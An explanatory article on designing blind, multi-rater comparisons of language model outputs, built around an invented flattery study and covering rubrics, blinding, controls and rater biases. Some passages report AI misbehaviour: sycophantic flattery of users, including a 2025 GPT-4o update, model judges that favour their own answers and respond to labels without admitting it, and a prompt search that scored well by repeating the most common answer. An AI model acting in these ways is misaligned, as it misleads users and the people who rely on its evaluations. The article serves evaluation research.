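# Blind multi-rater annotation and held-out comparison designs for rating language model behaviour

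## How does a blind, multi-rater comparison of language models work?

A blind, multi-rater comparison measures qualities of a language model's behaviour that no program can reliably score, such as honesty, harmfulness, bias and tone. Researchers give the same prompts to two or more versions of a model, hide which version wrote which answer, and have several people judge each answer independently against written instructions. They then count the judgments and compare the versions. Most parts of the method come from older fields, especially medicine.

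### Why some answers need a judge

Many model outputs, such as sums and code, can be checked against a known answer or a set of tests. For open-ended writing, older automatic metrics score how much a model's text overlaps with a reference text. *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a review from Tufts University and the US Army's DEVCOM Soldier Center, explains that overlap doesn't fully capture quality, because two answers can look alike but differ in truthfulness or safety, and two very different answers can be equally good.

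*Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) studies praise that exceeds what a user's contribution deserves. In its examples, a model warmly congratulates a five-year-old for solving a simple arithmetic problem, which the paper classes as warranted, and responds in much the same way to an engineer who solves a similar problem, which it classes as excessive. A list of forbidden phrases could not separate the two, because the difference lies in who the user is and what the user did. Vennemeyer and colleagues also built an automatic score for excess praise, but it still depended on human judgment, because they had to fit it to part of a set of 1,000 responses that two of them had labelled by hand and then test it on other labelled responses.

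Human raters get tired, misread instructions and have favourites. Most of the procedure is designed to keep these problems from affecting the results.

### An invented study

The following study is an illustration. Nobody ran it, and its numbers are made up.

A company suspects that its assistant flatters users, and its engineers propose two remedies. One is a new system prompt, the instructions the model receives before every conversation. The other is fine-tuning, which is further training, on examples of plainer answers. The study compares three versions of the assistant, called arms: the unchanged assistant, the assistant with the new system prompt, and the fine-tuned assistant. Each arm answers the same 100 prompts, in which users share a poem, a business plan or some code and ask for an opinion.

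That makes 300 answers, and five raters (the people who judge outputs) read all of them. An item is a prompt and the output or outputs that raters judge. Here each item has one answer, so there are 300 items, 100 per arm. An axis is a single quality, in this case flattery, and a vote is one rater's judgment of one item on one axis. Five votes on each of 300 items make 1,500 votes. If the company had also wanted to measure accuracy, that would have been a second axis with another 1,500 votes.

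The raters are blind, which means nobody tells them which arm produced an answer. The prompts are held out, which means nobody used them to develop the arms or write the rating instructions.

### From rubric to result

The team first collects 130 prompts and sets aside 100 of them, chosen at random, for the test. It uses only the other 30 for preparatory work. Without this split, the engineers could adjust the system prompt until it worked on the test prompts, and the team would learn little about how it performs on others.

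The next part is the rubric, the written instructions that define each rating and help prevent raters from interpreting it differently. Under the team's rubric, raters vote yes if the answer praises the user, or the user's work, more than the work deserves. They don't count agreement or sympathy. Vennemeyer and colleagues made the same distinction, classing "your feelings are understandable" as sympathy and "your idea is brilliant" as praise. According to *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models*, yes-or-no votes can improve agreement when the distinction is sharp but lose nuance, while five-point scales preserve nuance but let raters interpret the scale differently. A pairwise comparison, in which the rater picks the better of two answers, suits raters who struggle to apply an absolute scale consistently.

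How well raters agree may depend heavily on their instructions. In a follow-up experiment in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?* (2026), eight raters with brief instructions judged whether a model's predictions matched published papers. Their agreement was 0.135, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The model rater doing the same task had defined rubric levels and worked examples. This is weak evidence that the instructions mattered, because the figure rests on only 30 pairs with two or more raters and thin instructions are just one possible explanation.

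A pilot then tests the rubric on real answers, because an ambiguity is harder to fix after 1,500 votes. The five raters judge 20 answers to the spare prompts and compare their judgements. Suppose they disagree about answers that open by calling the user's question a great one. The team adds a rule that a stock opener alone does not count, tries again on fresh answers and discards all the pilot votes. Real pilots can take much longer. For *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026), Mei, Hsu and colleagues had people code research papers instead of model outputs. They revised their coding scheme over four rounds and then trained their coders for three weeks. The coders worked through ten papers alone, discussed their mistakes one-to-one with the lead authors, and then coded five more.

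Once the rubric is final, each arm answers the 100 held-out prompts. A colleague who will not rate anything removes all names from the 300 answers, gives each answer a random code, keeps the key in a separate file, and sends the answers to each rater in a different random order. Masking reduces the effect of raters' expectations, since a rater who knows that an answer came from the costly fine-tuned arm may look less hard for flattery in it. The order is shuffled because raters often grow stricter, laxer or tired as they go, and if all the unchanged assistant's answers came first, that drift would look like a difference between arms.

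Published studies withhold similar information from raters. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026), two raters saw the user's prompt, the response and the rubric, but not which model wrote the response or how users had accessed it. The raters in *Beyond the Assistant Turn* (2026) also saw no label or rationale from the automatic judge. This matters when the ratings are meant to check the judge, because raters who can see its label may adopt it.

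Each rater then votes alone. Having five raters keeps one unusually strict person from deciding the outcome, but only if they judge independently. If they talk while rating, one confident rater can sway the others, and a four-to-one split is then weaker evidence than it appears. For this reason, the three raters in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026), who labelled 48 interactions in a pilot, discussed nothing until all had finished.

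Before anyone opens the key, the team writes down how it will combine the votes, which answers it will exclude and which arms it will compare. Here, an answer counts as flattering if at least three of the five raters say it is. Without a written plan, the team could try several rules and keep the one that favours the remedy it prefers. The team then unblinds the answers, using the key to match the codes to the arms. By majority vote, 40 of the unchanged assistant's 100 answers are flattering, compared with 28 with the new system prompt and 22 after fine-tuning.

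Because every arm answered the same prompts, the team can also compare answers prompt by prompt. With the new system prompt, 18 prompts that had drawn flattering answers no longer did, and 6 that had drawn plain answers now drew flattering ones, which accounts for the drop from 40 to 28. If each arm had received different prompts, some of that gap might have come from one set containing worse poems. Whether a difference of 12 in 100 is more than luck depends on the number of items and votes.

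### Reliability and validity

Those numbers could be unreliable or invalid. They are reliable if other raters, given the same rubric and answers, would vote the same way, and valid if the votes measure flattery rather than something that tends to accompany it.

Reliability alone does not make a measure valid. Suppose the five raters marked every answer that contained an exclamation mark. They would agree on all 300 items, but they would be measuring punctuation, and an arm could score zero by dropping its exclamation marks while still telling every user that the poem was a masterpiece. *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* gives a less contrived example, in which raters consistently prefer longer answers even though length has nothing to do with correctness. A valid measure does still need some reliability, because random votes could not track flattery or anything else.

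In a study by Vennemeyer and colleagues, two of the authors labelled praise as warranted or excessive and reached an agreement of 0.742 (again with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect). The team then recruited two schoolteachers, each with more than 30 years in the classroom, and gave them a definition of praise but no training. The teachers agreed with each other at 0.581 and with the authors at 0.454 on average. Evidently, people outside the research team can recognise excessive praise, but the drop from 0.742 to 0.454 suggests that part of the authors' agreement came from an understanding the teachers did not share. An agreement coefficient cannot show whose understanding is right, and Vennemeyer and colleagues write that there is no value-free threshold at which praise becomes excessive.

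Low agreement between raters can mean different things. *Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* recommends keeping disagreement as part of the result when the quality being rated is subjective, and treating it as a warning when the answer can be checked and the stakes are high, as with a dangerous drug combination.

A well-run measurement of the wrong quality can do damage. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the offline evaluations had generally looked good and that the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Those tests may well have measured liking accurately, but none of OpenAI's pre-deployment evaluations tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the behaviour was slightly off, but the company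 launched the update and began to withdraw it within days.

A valid measure of flattery does not measure how flattery affects users. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment (its plan was filed publicly in advance) with 1,500 participants and 30 decision tasks. For each task, participants got either no chat, a chat with an ordinary AI model, or a chat with one prompted to be more sycophantic. The ordinary model was more flattering than critical in all 30 tasks. Yet talking to it brought participants who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations, although 82.3% of the 249 experts surveyed had expected it to push them apart. The company in the illustration could therefore say that its new system prompt reduced flattery, but it would need a different experiment to find out whether users then made better decisions.

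### Where the parts came from

Blinding is the oldest part of the design. In 1784 a French royal commission investigated mesmerism, whose followers claimed to sense an invisible "vital fluid". Blindfolded subjects could not pick out the objects that supposedly held the fluid. Random ordering with a concealed key became standard in medicine much later. *Mechanisms and direction of allocation bias in randomised clinical trials* traces it to the UK Medical Research Council's 1948 trial of streptomycin for tuberculosis. Bradford Hill drew up the random sequence for that trial, and sealed envelopes hid it from the people enrolling patients. In a model comparison, the colleague who holds the separate key file does the same job as those envelopes.

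Content analysts, social scientists who sort texts such as news articles into categories, had to show that a second coder would sort the same texts the same way. They and psychologists developed the coefficients of agreement between raters that studies of language models now use. Researchers in machine translation applied these methods to computer output. In 1966 a US government advisory committee, ALPAC, published an experiment in which people rated human and machine translations from Russian, scoring intelligibility and faithfulness to the original separately. Since 2006 researchers have run yearly translation competitions in which people judge rival systems on the same unseen test texts.

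### Present practice

*Human Evaluation of Large Language Models* argues that researchers should treat human judgment as a measuring instrument that can be wrong. It recommends hiding model identities, randomising the order of responses, limiting session length and reporting uncertainty with every average. It also offers a framework, STEP-V, for choosing between human and automatic evaluation according to the stakes, the type of task, the evaluators available, the purpose and the volume of outputs. The framework is still conceptual, and nobody has shown that using it leads to better studies.

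In practice, studies usually do less than the review advises. Mei and colleagues read 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people evaluated long model-written texts. Where a paper gave the number of raters, three was the most common figure, and the median number of items was 170. The invented study, with five raters and 300 items, is therefore relatively large. About half of the papers described the instructions given to raters. Of the papers with more than one rater, 51% reported how well the raters agreed. None used a power analysis, the standard calculation of how many items a study needs to detect a difference of a given size.

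A broader audit, *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), found similar gaps. It used a language model to extract the details of 2,667 rating and labelling tasks from papers published between 2018 and 2025. The papers mentioned rater training for 18.7% of the tasks and released the guidelines for 34.1%. These figures measure only what the papers reported, and some teams surely trained their raters without reporting it. Reporting was consistently poorer when people were evaluating a model's output than when they were building a dataset.

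## What does blinding hide from raters, and how much does it change their ratings?

The most familiar form of blinding hides the model's name, but raters can also be swayed by knowing which arm of the study an answer came from, what the researchers hope to find, how other raters voted, or what score an automatic judge gave. Researchers can hide some of these and leave others in view, so readers learn little from the word "blind" unless they are told what was hidden.

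### What a study can hide

A rater who has read that a model tops the leaderboards may give its vague answers the benefit of the doubt. Hiding the model's name prevents this, but it doesn't always hide which arm an answer came from. In the invented flattery study, all three arms are versions of the same assistant, so the model's name wouldn't tell raters which arm produced an answer. Their hopes or doubts about the remedies can still affect their votes unless the arm is hidden too.

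The hypothesis is harder to hide because the rubric reveals much of it. Raters looking for flattery in 300 answers can guess that the study is about flattery, and may start to see more of it. This does the most damage when they also know which arm each answer comes from, since they can then see extra flattery in one arm but not another. If the arms stay hidden, the bias will tend to shift ratings in every arm in the same direction, which distorts the absolute figures more than the differences between arms.

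Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) used partial blinding of this kind in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*. Five members of their lab checked an automatic judge's scores for work that participants had produced with a language model. All five knew the project's general aims, but none knew which model a participant had used, what the researchers had told the participant about it, or what score the automatic judge had given.

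Hiding other raters' votes prevents conformity, which seems to be as much a problem for model raters (language models that judge outputs) as for people. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) cites experiments in which persuasive cues, including majority opinions, raised model raters' scores for incorrect solutions to maths problems. The cues didn't change the solutions, so the higher scores can't have reflected better quality.

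An automatic score can pull human raters towards it in much the same way. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports a preregistered experiment in which 410 people made more than 7,000 annotations, some with a language model's suggested labels in view. The suggestions made people more confident but no faster, and people adopted so many that the overall mix of labels moved towards the model's. When the researchers used the assisted labels as an answer key for grading language models, the models' F1 score, a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1 that balances missed cases against false alarms, was on some labels as much as 0.56 higher than against labels from unassisted people. The scores rose because people had partly copied the answer key from model suggestions, not because the models had improved.

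*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports that model raters, too, are less independent when they are shown earlier scores. A pipeline that passes one judge's score to the next therefore collects fewer independent ratings than it has judges.

Blinding raters limits what they know about the responses they rate. Some people also use "double-blind" to describe hiding the test prompts from a model's developers, which guards against a different problem.

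### Staged unblinding

Sometimes raters have to see the automatic score because their job is to evaluate it. Staged unblinding makes them commit to their own judgment before they see the score.

Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, used it to check BusinessCaseBench, a set of 615 questions from business-school cases. An automated pipeline turns each instructor's solution into a checklist rubric, and a model rater grades answers against it. Three annotators with experience of grading business-school work tested this pipeline in seven steps:

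1. They read the case, the question and the instructor's solution, and decided whether the question and solution were usable.
2. They each wrote a rubric of their own, with at least three criteria, before seeing the model's answer.
3. They read the answer and marked which of their own criteria it met, which produced a human score.
4. They saw the automated rubric and rated it acceptable, mainly acceptable or unacceptable.
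5. They saw the automated score, with the model rater's reasoning, and rated that too.
6. They compared the two rubrics side by side.
7. They compared the two scores and said which they preferred, or that the two were equivalent.

The annotators wrote their rubrics before reading the model's answer, so they couldn't tailor the criteria to it. They also recorded their own scores before seeing the automated score, so it couldn't anchor theirs.

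Patel and colleagues compared human and automated scores on ten assignments that all three annotators completed. Before the reveal, the scores had a rank correlation of 0.54, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Human and automated scores were within ten percentage points of each other in 40% of comparisons. The annotators were that close to one another only slightly more often, in 46.7% of pairs. After the reveal, they rated 96% of the automated scores acceptable or mainly acceptable, and in 74% of comparisons they preferred the automated score or called the two equivalent.

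The figures from before the reveal are better evidence, because it is much easier to accept a score that comes with an explanation than to arrive at it alone. On one assignment, the annotators' own scores ranged from 0% to 100%, so the automated score must have been far from at least one of them, yet only one annotator called it unacceptable. But the blind figures cover only ten assignments, and the annotators and the pipeline both worked from the instructor's solution, which would have made their scores more similar even if the blinding was perfect.

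### How a description changes people's ratings

Morabito and colleagues tested how much a model's supposed identity matters to its users by misleading some of them about which model they were using. They recruited 162 people in the United States through an online platform. Each person used one of six models, three GPT models from OpenAI and three Claude models from Anthropic, ranging from GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.

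Before using the model, participants read a web page that gave a name, a release year and scores for reasoning, speed and creativity. The page described the actual model to 54 participants, a stronger model from the same family to another 54 (the "oversold" group), and a weaker one to the remaining 54 (the "undersold" group). Someone using GPT-3.5 might have believed it was GPT-5, or vice versa.

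Everyone then worked with the model to recreate a target picture, write a message applying for a sales job, and invent funny acronyms. Before and after these tasks, they rated the model on two questionnaires, one about its usefulness and ease of use and the other about how intelligent it seemed.

| Average rating before use | Oversold | Matched | Undersold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness and ease of use (1 to 5) | 4.21 | 4.05 | 3.96 |
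| Perceived intelligence (1 to 7) | 5.46 | 5.33 | 4.79 |

The gap between the oversold and undersold groups was 0.43 standard deviations for usefulness and 0.66 for intelligence. Using the model narrowed the gap, but Morabito and colleagues report that it didn't fully close. Participants revised their ratings upwards if the model had been undersold and downwards if it had been oversold, and they made larger revisions when the description had been further from the truth.

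GPT-5 scored every submission against a rubric. More capable models led to better work (a regression coefficient of 0.44, p = 0.0006), while the description had no detectable effect (0.14, p = 0.276). Whether the model had met a participant's expectations predicted how far their opinion of it moved, but the quality of their work did not.

The description also changed how people worked. On the acronym task, participants who were given a description that undersold the model sent fewer, longer messages and built more on its suggestions, while those given one that oversold it tended to send short commands. In any study where raters hold their own conversations with a model, their expectations will already have shaped the conversation by the time they vote on it. Researchers would therefore have to hide the model's name before the first prompt, not just at the rating stage.

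These results are impressions of a whole session with a single model. The effect could well be smaller when raters compare two answers side by side, because they have more than a model's reputation to judge by. Morabito and colleagues also didn't correct their p-values for the number of tests they ran. The difference in perceived intelligence before use (p = 0.0009) would remain significant after most corrections, but the difference in usefulness (p = 0.029) might not.

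The evidence that the gap persisted after use is weaker than the evidence for the initial gap, because the paper's listed tests cover the ratings before use and the change in ratings afterwards, but none directly compares the groups' final ratings. The paper is also inconsistent about when the first ratings were collected. In the procedure section, the first questionnaires come before the page that introduced the model, but the rest of the paper treats the first ratings as a response to that page. If the procedure section were right, the description couldn't have caused the initial gap. This is probably a wording error, since randomly assigned groups would rarely differ by chance as much as these did in their ratings of perceived intelligence.

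The finding about output quality also calls for some caution, because noisy ratings could have hidden a small effect of the description. When the blind lab members rated a sample of the work, their scores had an average correlation of only about 0.30 with GPT-5's, and about the same with each other's.

Even so, the study gives good reason to hide identities from human raters, or at least to measure the raters' expectations, and Morabito and colleagues recommend doing one or the other. They leave open whether naming the model being rated would shift a model rater's scores in the same way.

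### Model raters and their own answers

Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, a study of self-preference, the tendency of a model rater to favour its own answers. Eight models answered the same 620 clinical questions, which practising US physicians had submitted to a medical search platform. Two models came from each of the GPT (OpenAI), Claude (Anthropic), Gemini (Google) and Qwen families. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question from best to worst, with the model names hidden and the answers in random order, which produced 4,960 rankings.

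A model that usually ranks its own answers above the others may be showing self-preference, or its answers may be better. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above the others in 99.4% of comparisons, but the eight raters together also ranked its answers first more often than any other model's.

Ansari and colleagues got round this problem by holding the answer fixed and varying the rater. They took the average rank that the seven outside raters gave an answer and subtracted the rank it received from the model that wrote it. For model *j*'s answer to question *q*, where *r* with subscripts *k*, *q* and *j* is the rank that rater *k* gives that answer, the bias is

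$$D_{jq} = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{k \neq j} r_{kqj} - r_{jqj}$$

Suppose outside raters rank a model's answer fifth on average, and the model itself ranks it third. Since first is best, the bias is 5 − 3 = +2 positions. The calculation compares rankings of the same answer, so a model isn't scored as biased just because it writes well, and a model that writes badly can still show bias.

On average, the models placed their own answers 1.22 positions higher than the outside raters did (95% confidence interval 1.18 to 1.26). The largest possible difference is seven positions. All eight models favoured themselves, by amounts from 0.32 to 2.94. Here are four of them:

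| Model | Average rank from all eight raters | Own answer ranked above a competitor's | Bias in positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.30 | 89.5% | +2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.37 | 93.7% | +2.22 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.89 | 99.4% | +0.97 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 6.99 | 18.8% | +0.32 |

Qwen 3.8 27B ranked its own answers a little higher than the outside raters did. Those answers were the weakest of the eight and it usually ranked them near the bottom, so it doesn't appear to favour them if you count only wins.

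However, the bias figures don't allow a fair comparison between models. Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answers first nearly every time, but outside raters ranked them about second, so the gap could be at most roughly one position. Outside raters ranked GPT-5.6 Sol's answers lower, which made a larger gap possible.

Ansari and colleagues also compared scores on a five-point scale and got a different result. GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than the outside raters did, although it ranked them above 93.7% of competing answers. This is what one would expect from a rater that scores every answer harshly. The main analysis uses ranks because they remove the effect of this harshness.

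Holding the answer fixed can't show whose ranking is right. A model might have a sound idea of what a good clinical answer looks like and apply it both when writing and when judging, and the outside raters might have worse judgment. Only an external standard could distinguish this from favouritism towards its own answers, and the blinded physician review that would have provided one was incomplete when the paper appeared.

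For 200 of the questions, the eight models ranked the same answers again with every author's name shown. Self-preference fell from 1.24 positions with names hidden to 1.15 with names shown, a change of −0.094 (95% confidence interval −0.148 to −0.040), or about 8%. Hiding the names therefore did not reduce self-preference, and may have made it very slightly stronger.

The rubric doesn't seem to explain the bias either. When the models ranked the answers to 100 questions without any written criteria, the bias was 1.26 positions. In 200 simulated consultations with patients, it was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62 positions depending on how much of the conversation the raters saw.

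### When names do matter to model raters

Names can affect model raters. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude judge one another's texts with no names, true names or false names attached. False names caused the largest shifts. Gemini's preference for text bearing Claude's name, for example, rose from 11.32% to 51.35%.

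Other labels have similar effects. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that model raters most favoured answers labelled as coming from an expert, then those labelled as coming from a human, a language model and an unknown source, in that order. GPT-4o picked the first of two answers 18 percentage points more often when it was labelled "expert" and the second "unknown" than when the labels were swapped. The models almost never mentioned the labels when explaining their choices, so a researcher reading the explanations would miss most of this bias.

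Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, separated the effect of labels from that of prose style. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 story ingredients from the same list of 200 ready-made sentences. The models then rated the selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence. No model had written any of the sentences, so the ratings could not reflect a preference for a model's prose style.

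In the blind condition, self-preference almost disappeared. Some models gave their own selections higher marks, but mostly because those selections were good and other raters also scored them highly. Adjusted for selection quality and rater strictness, the average advantage was 0.003 points, excluding two models that gave most selections one of two neighbouring scores and so barely distinguished between them. With those two models included, the average was 0.181 points.

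Chae and colleagues then told the models that a selection was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", and half the time this was false. Selections averaged about 4.9 points with the "own" label and 4.5 with the other, and all ten models gave higher scores under the "own" label. Who had really made the selection hardly mattered. Under the "own" label, a model's real selections averaged 4.92 and other models' selections averaged 4.91.

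Ansari and colleagues found self-preference that names barely affected, while Chae and colleagues found a clear effect of labels but no self-preference in blind ratings. The most likely explanation is that blind self-preference comes from something in the text, such as its style or the kind of evidence it uses, and that labels matter more when a rater has little other information. The wording of the labels may also matter, because "your own selection" is unmistakable, whereas a model may not recognise a product name as its own. A label also probably has less effect when a rater ranks eight full answers side by side than when it scores a single list. These are guesses, since the studies differed in too many ways to tell which difference mattered.

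There is little reason to leave names in, because removing them takes almost no effort and seeing them shifts raters' judgements a good deal in some settings.

### What stays visible

Blinding removes only the label from an answer, and *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) found that anonymous outputs can often be attributed to the model that wrote them. Style can affect ratings even when the rater doesn't identify the model. The model raters in the clinical study could have favoured their own answers by rating a familiar style higher, without working out which answers were theirs.

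Raters can also see how long each answer is. In the clinical study, an answer twice as long ranked 1.31 positions better on average, after Ansari and colleagues accounted for the question, the rater, the model that wrote the answer and its place in the list. Longer answers may deserve some of that advantage, because they can contain more useful detail. But if raters like length for its own sake and one arm of a study has longer answers than another, blinding will not stop that preference from creating a difference between the arms. Collecting more votes will not prevent this either if most raters share the preference.

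Formatting can also reveal which answers came from which arm. Suppose that in the flattery study the fine-tuned assistant drops the headings and bullet points that the other two arms use. Raters will soon notice two kinds of answer, and some will guess which kind comes from the fine-tuned assistant. The team could strip the formatting from all 300 answers before anyone rates them, but then raters would be judging something that users never see. That is probably acceptable for rating factual accuracy, but it may not be for tone or clarity, because layout is part of what the team wants to rate. Cutting long answers to a common length is even riskier, because it might remove the sentence that flatters the user.

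A team can check how well its blinding worked by asking raters, after their last vote, to guess which arm produced each answer. With three equally common arms, random guesses would be right about a third of the time. A higher rate doesn't prove that the votes were biased. If the fine-tuning did reduce flattery, raters could recognise that arm by its lack of flattery, which is what they were asked to judge. Recognising it by its missing bullet points is more worrying, so the team should also ask raters what they based each guess on.

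## How are the arms of a comparison chosen and kept comparable?

A study can only compare the arms it includes. In the invented flattery study, raters found 40 of the unchanged assistant's 100 answers flattering, against 28 with the new system prompt and 22 after fine-tuning. If the team had tested only the two remedies, it would have learned that fine-tuning left less flattery than the prompt, but not whether either remedy was better than doing nothing.

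### What each arm adds

Fine-tuning produced a drop from 40 to 22, but a few sentences of instruction in the system prompt achieved 12 of those 18 points, which weakens the case for paying for fine-tuning. That case would have looked strong if the team had instead compared fine-tuning with the unchanged assistant.

| Arms in the study | What the team can find out |
|---|---|
| New prompt, fine-tuning | Which remedy leaves less flattery, but not whether either one helps |
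| Unchanged, fine-tuning | Whether fine-tuning helps, but not whether something cheaper would do |
| Unchanged, new prompt, fine-tuning | How much fine-tuning adds to what a prompt can achieve |
| The same three, and fine-tuning on ordinary answers | Whether the plainer examples mattered, or any further training would have worked |

*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Leqi and colleagues, 2026) shows why the last row matters. It tested whether people prefer a model adapted to their own tastes, bringing back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated model answers two years earlier. Each person talked, blind, to four models: an off-the-shelf Llama model, one whose prompt described the person, one fine-tuned on everyone's pooled ratings, and one fine-tuned to use the person's own ratings. People preferred both fine-tuned models to the other two, but the personalised one did only slightly better than the pooled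 one. Without the pooled arm, readers would have credited personalisation with a gain that came mostly from fine-tuning on human ratings in general.

A trivial arm, such as one that gives the same answer to every question, can be just as informative. Xu and Chen (2026), in *What Does a Harness Repair?*, used an automatic search to find better prompts for Qwen3-14B on a benchmark about ageing. Two of the resulting set-ups scored 54.0% and 54.5%, about 34 percentage points above the model's starting score of 20.3%, but giving the same answer to every question would have scored 53.9%. Both set-ups answered "Yes" to more than 94% of the benchmark's mortality questions, so the search had mostly found a way to make the model repeat the most common answer.

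The flattery study has a trivial arm too. An assistant that replied "Thanks for sharing this" to every prompt would presumably score 0 out of 100 for flattery, though it would be useless. The team doesn't need to pay raters to confirm this, but the example should make them wary of choosing a remedy by flattery count alone.

### Arms with a known answer

A control arm tests the procedure rather than a remedy. The team could run the same 100 prompts through the unchanged assistant again and give the new answers their own codes. The true difference between the two sets is zero, so this null arm should also score about 40. A score of 60 would suggest a fault in the procedure, such as a mistake in the key.

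Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, ran this check on model raters by generating two extra sets of answers from each of twelve systems. At a 0.05 threshold, about 5% of comparisons between identical systems should be significant by chance. In fact 2.5% were, so the procedure did not produce more false positives than expected.

The opposite kind of control contains a difference that raters should find. For the flattery study, the team could tell the assistant to praise everything lavishly. If the raters flagged only 45 of those answers, they would be missing a lot of flattery, and a tie between two other arms would be very weak evidence that those arms were equally flattering. Raters who catch lavish praise may still miss the milder kind that separates the real arms, so a control with a difference closer to the one the team hopes to detect is more useful.

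Null controls have a similar weakness. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026), model raters compared identical plain texts in both orders and called every pair a tie. This suggested that order didn't affect them, but it did affect the same raters' verdicts when one answer had what looked like citations.

### Should every rater see every arm?

In a crossed design, such as the flattery study, each rater judges every arm's answer to a prompt. In a split design, different raters judge different arms, and the main risk is that a difference between raters will be mistaken for a difference between arms. Suppose that, given the same 100 answers, a strict rater would call 45 flattering and a lenient rater would call 30 flattering. If the strict rater reads only the unchanged assistant's answers and the lenient rater reads only the fine-tuned assistant's, fine-tuning will appear to reduce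 flattery by 15 percentage points even if it had no effect. When both raters read both arms, the strict rater raises the count for both, so strictness is not mistaken for an effect of fine-tuning.

Crossed designs take more of each rater's time. In *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), each participant made 620 ratings, which took about 60 hours. The study balanced the order of the answers so that any fatigue would affect every model equally.

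Crossing also allows carry-over, where one answer changes how a rater sees the next. After reading that a poem is a masterpiece, a rater may find "a lovely first draft" restrained. Balancing the order of the arms spreads this effect evenly across them but doesn't remove it. Three arms can appear in six orders, and if raters see all six equally often, each arm appears equally often in each position and equally often directly after each of the others. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) used a sequence of this kind for model raters. The method assumes that a gushing answer affects whatever follows it by about the same amount.

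Splitting the work among evaluators lets a team cover more material. *A Multi-Stage Agentic Framework for Effective Counter-Narrative Generation and Refinement* (2026) had 130 texts to compare, or 8,385 possible pairs. Each of five evaluators judged a separate set of 170 pairs for each claim that the texts addressed. Because no two evaluators judged the same pair, the study couldn't directly measure how well they agreed.

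A compromise is to split the prompts among the five raters, so that each judges all three arms' answers to 20 prompts. This cuts the reading by four-fifths, and a strict rater still affects every arm equally.

### The stable-ranking study and what followed

The best-known evidence for keeping arms together comes from machine translation. For *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) collected nearly 140,000 ratings of translations from English into German and Chinese. Professional translators marked errors in one translation at a time. Three people rated every system's translation of each document, so Riley and colleagues could use subsets of the ratings to simulate many smaller studies and see how often those studies agreed.

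They simulated three ways of assigning translations to raters. In the first, one rater got all the systems' translations of a given document. In the second, each rater got equal numbers of translations from every system, but not necessarily of the same documents. The third had neither rule, so one rater could end up with far more of one system's output than another's.

Each method of assigning translations to raters was scored by the proportion of pairs of simulated studies in which every statistically significant difference in one study pointed the same way in the other. For English to German, giving one rater all the translations of a document roughly doubled this proportion compared with having no rule. Giving each rater equal numbers of translations from each system also helped, but generally less. That makes sense, because equal numbers only cancel out a rater's general harshness. A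 rater may also be especially harsh about, for example, informal language in news articles, and that affects systems equally only if the rater sees every system's translation of the same article.

Teams that have already split their raters badly can partly correct the scores by subtracting each rater's average from that rater's scores and dividing by their spread. This helped most in the simulated studies that had no grouping rule. But Riley and colleagues studied only expert raters and one task, and they point out that a more stable ranking could still be less accurate.

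A later paper, *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (Song, Riley and colleagues, 2025), compared ratings by the same three people when they saw each translation alone and when they saw it on the same screen as a competing translation. When two Chinese-to-English translations contained the same error, raters marked the same words in 67.5% of cases if they saw the translations together and 26.8% if they saw them separately. Agreement between raters was also higher when they saw the translations together, but it remained low.

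*Contrastive ESA* (Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) tested showing raters up to four translations at once. Three worked best, cutting the average time per passage from 77.8 to 53.7 seconds and reducing disagreement between raters. A stronger translation on the same screen lowered a translation's score by only about half a point out of 100, while the average scores of the best and worst systems differed by almost 19 points. Zouhar and colleagues chose at random which translations appeared together, so no system was always next to the strongest one.

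Model raters seem to gain less from seeing outputs side by side. In *Beyond Prompts* (2026), three models generally ranked translation systems better when they saw two translations together, but they missed more individual errors.

### Position bias

Position bias, the tendency to favour one of two answers because of the order they appear in, seems to be much worse in model raters than in people. Zouhar and colleagues found little sign of it among their translators. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), people chose the second of two randomly ordered responses almost exactly half the time, while all three model raters favoured it and one chose it more than 60% of the time. When Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play the part of each of their participants, it showed more position bias than the participants had.

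Position bias differs between model raters, so a team can't apply a standard correction for it. *BayesJudge* (2026) estimated almost no position effect for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and a strong preference for the second answer in Claude Haiku 4.5. The model raters in *PRIMEAPE* (2026) favoured the first answer on average.

Anand had four model raters compare each of twelve systems with a fixed rival, in both orders. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when it came first. The median improvement in 53 published comparisons of win rates was 7.0 points, so an arm that always came first could show an improvement as large as the typical published one because of its position alone. The advantage also varied between systems and reached 25 points for one. Only 15.9% of the papers Anand audited reported controlling the order.

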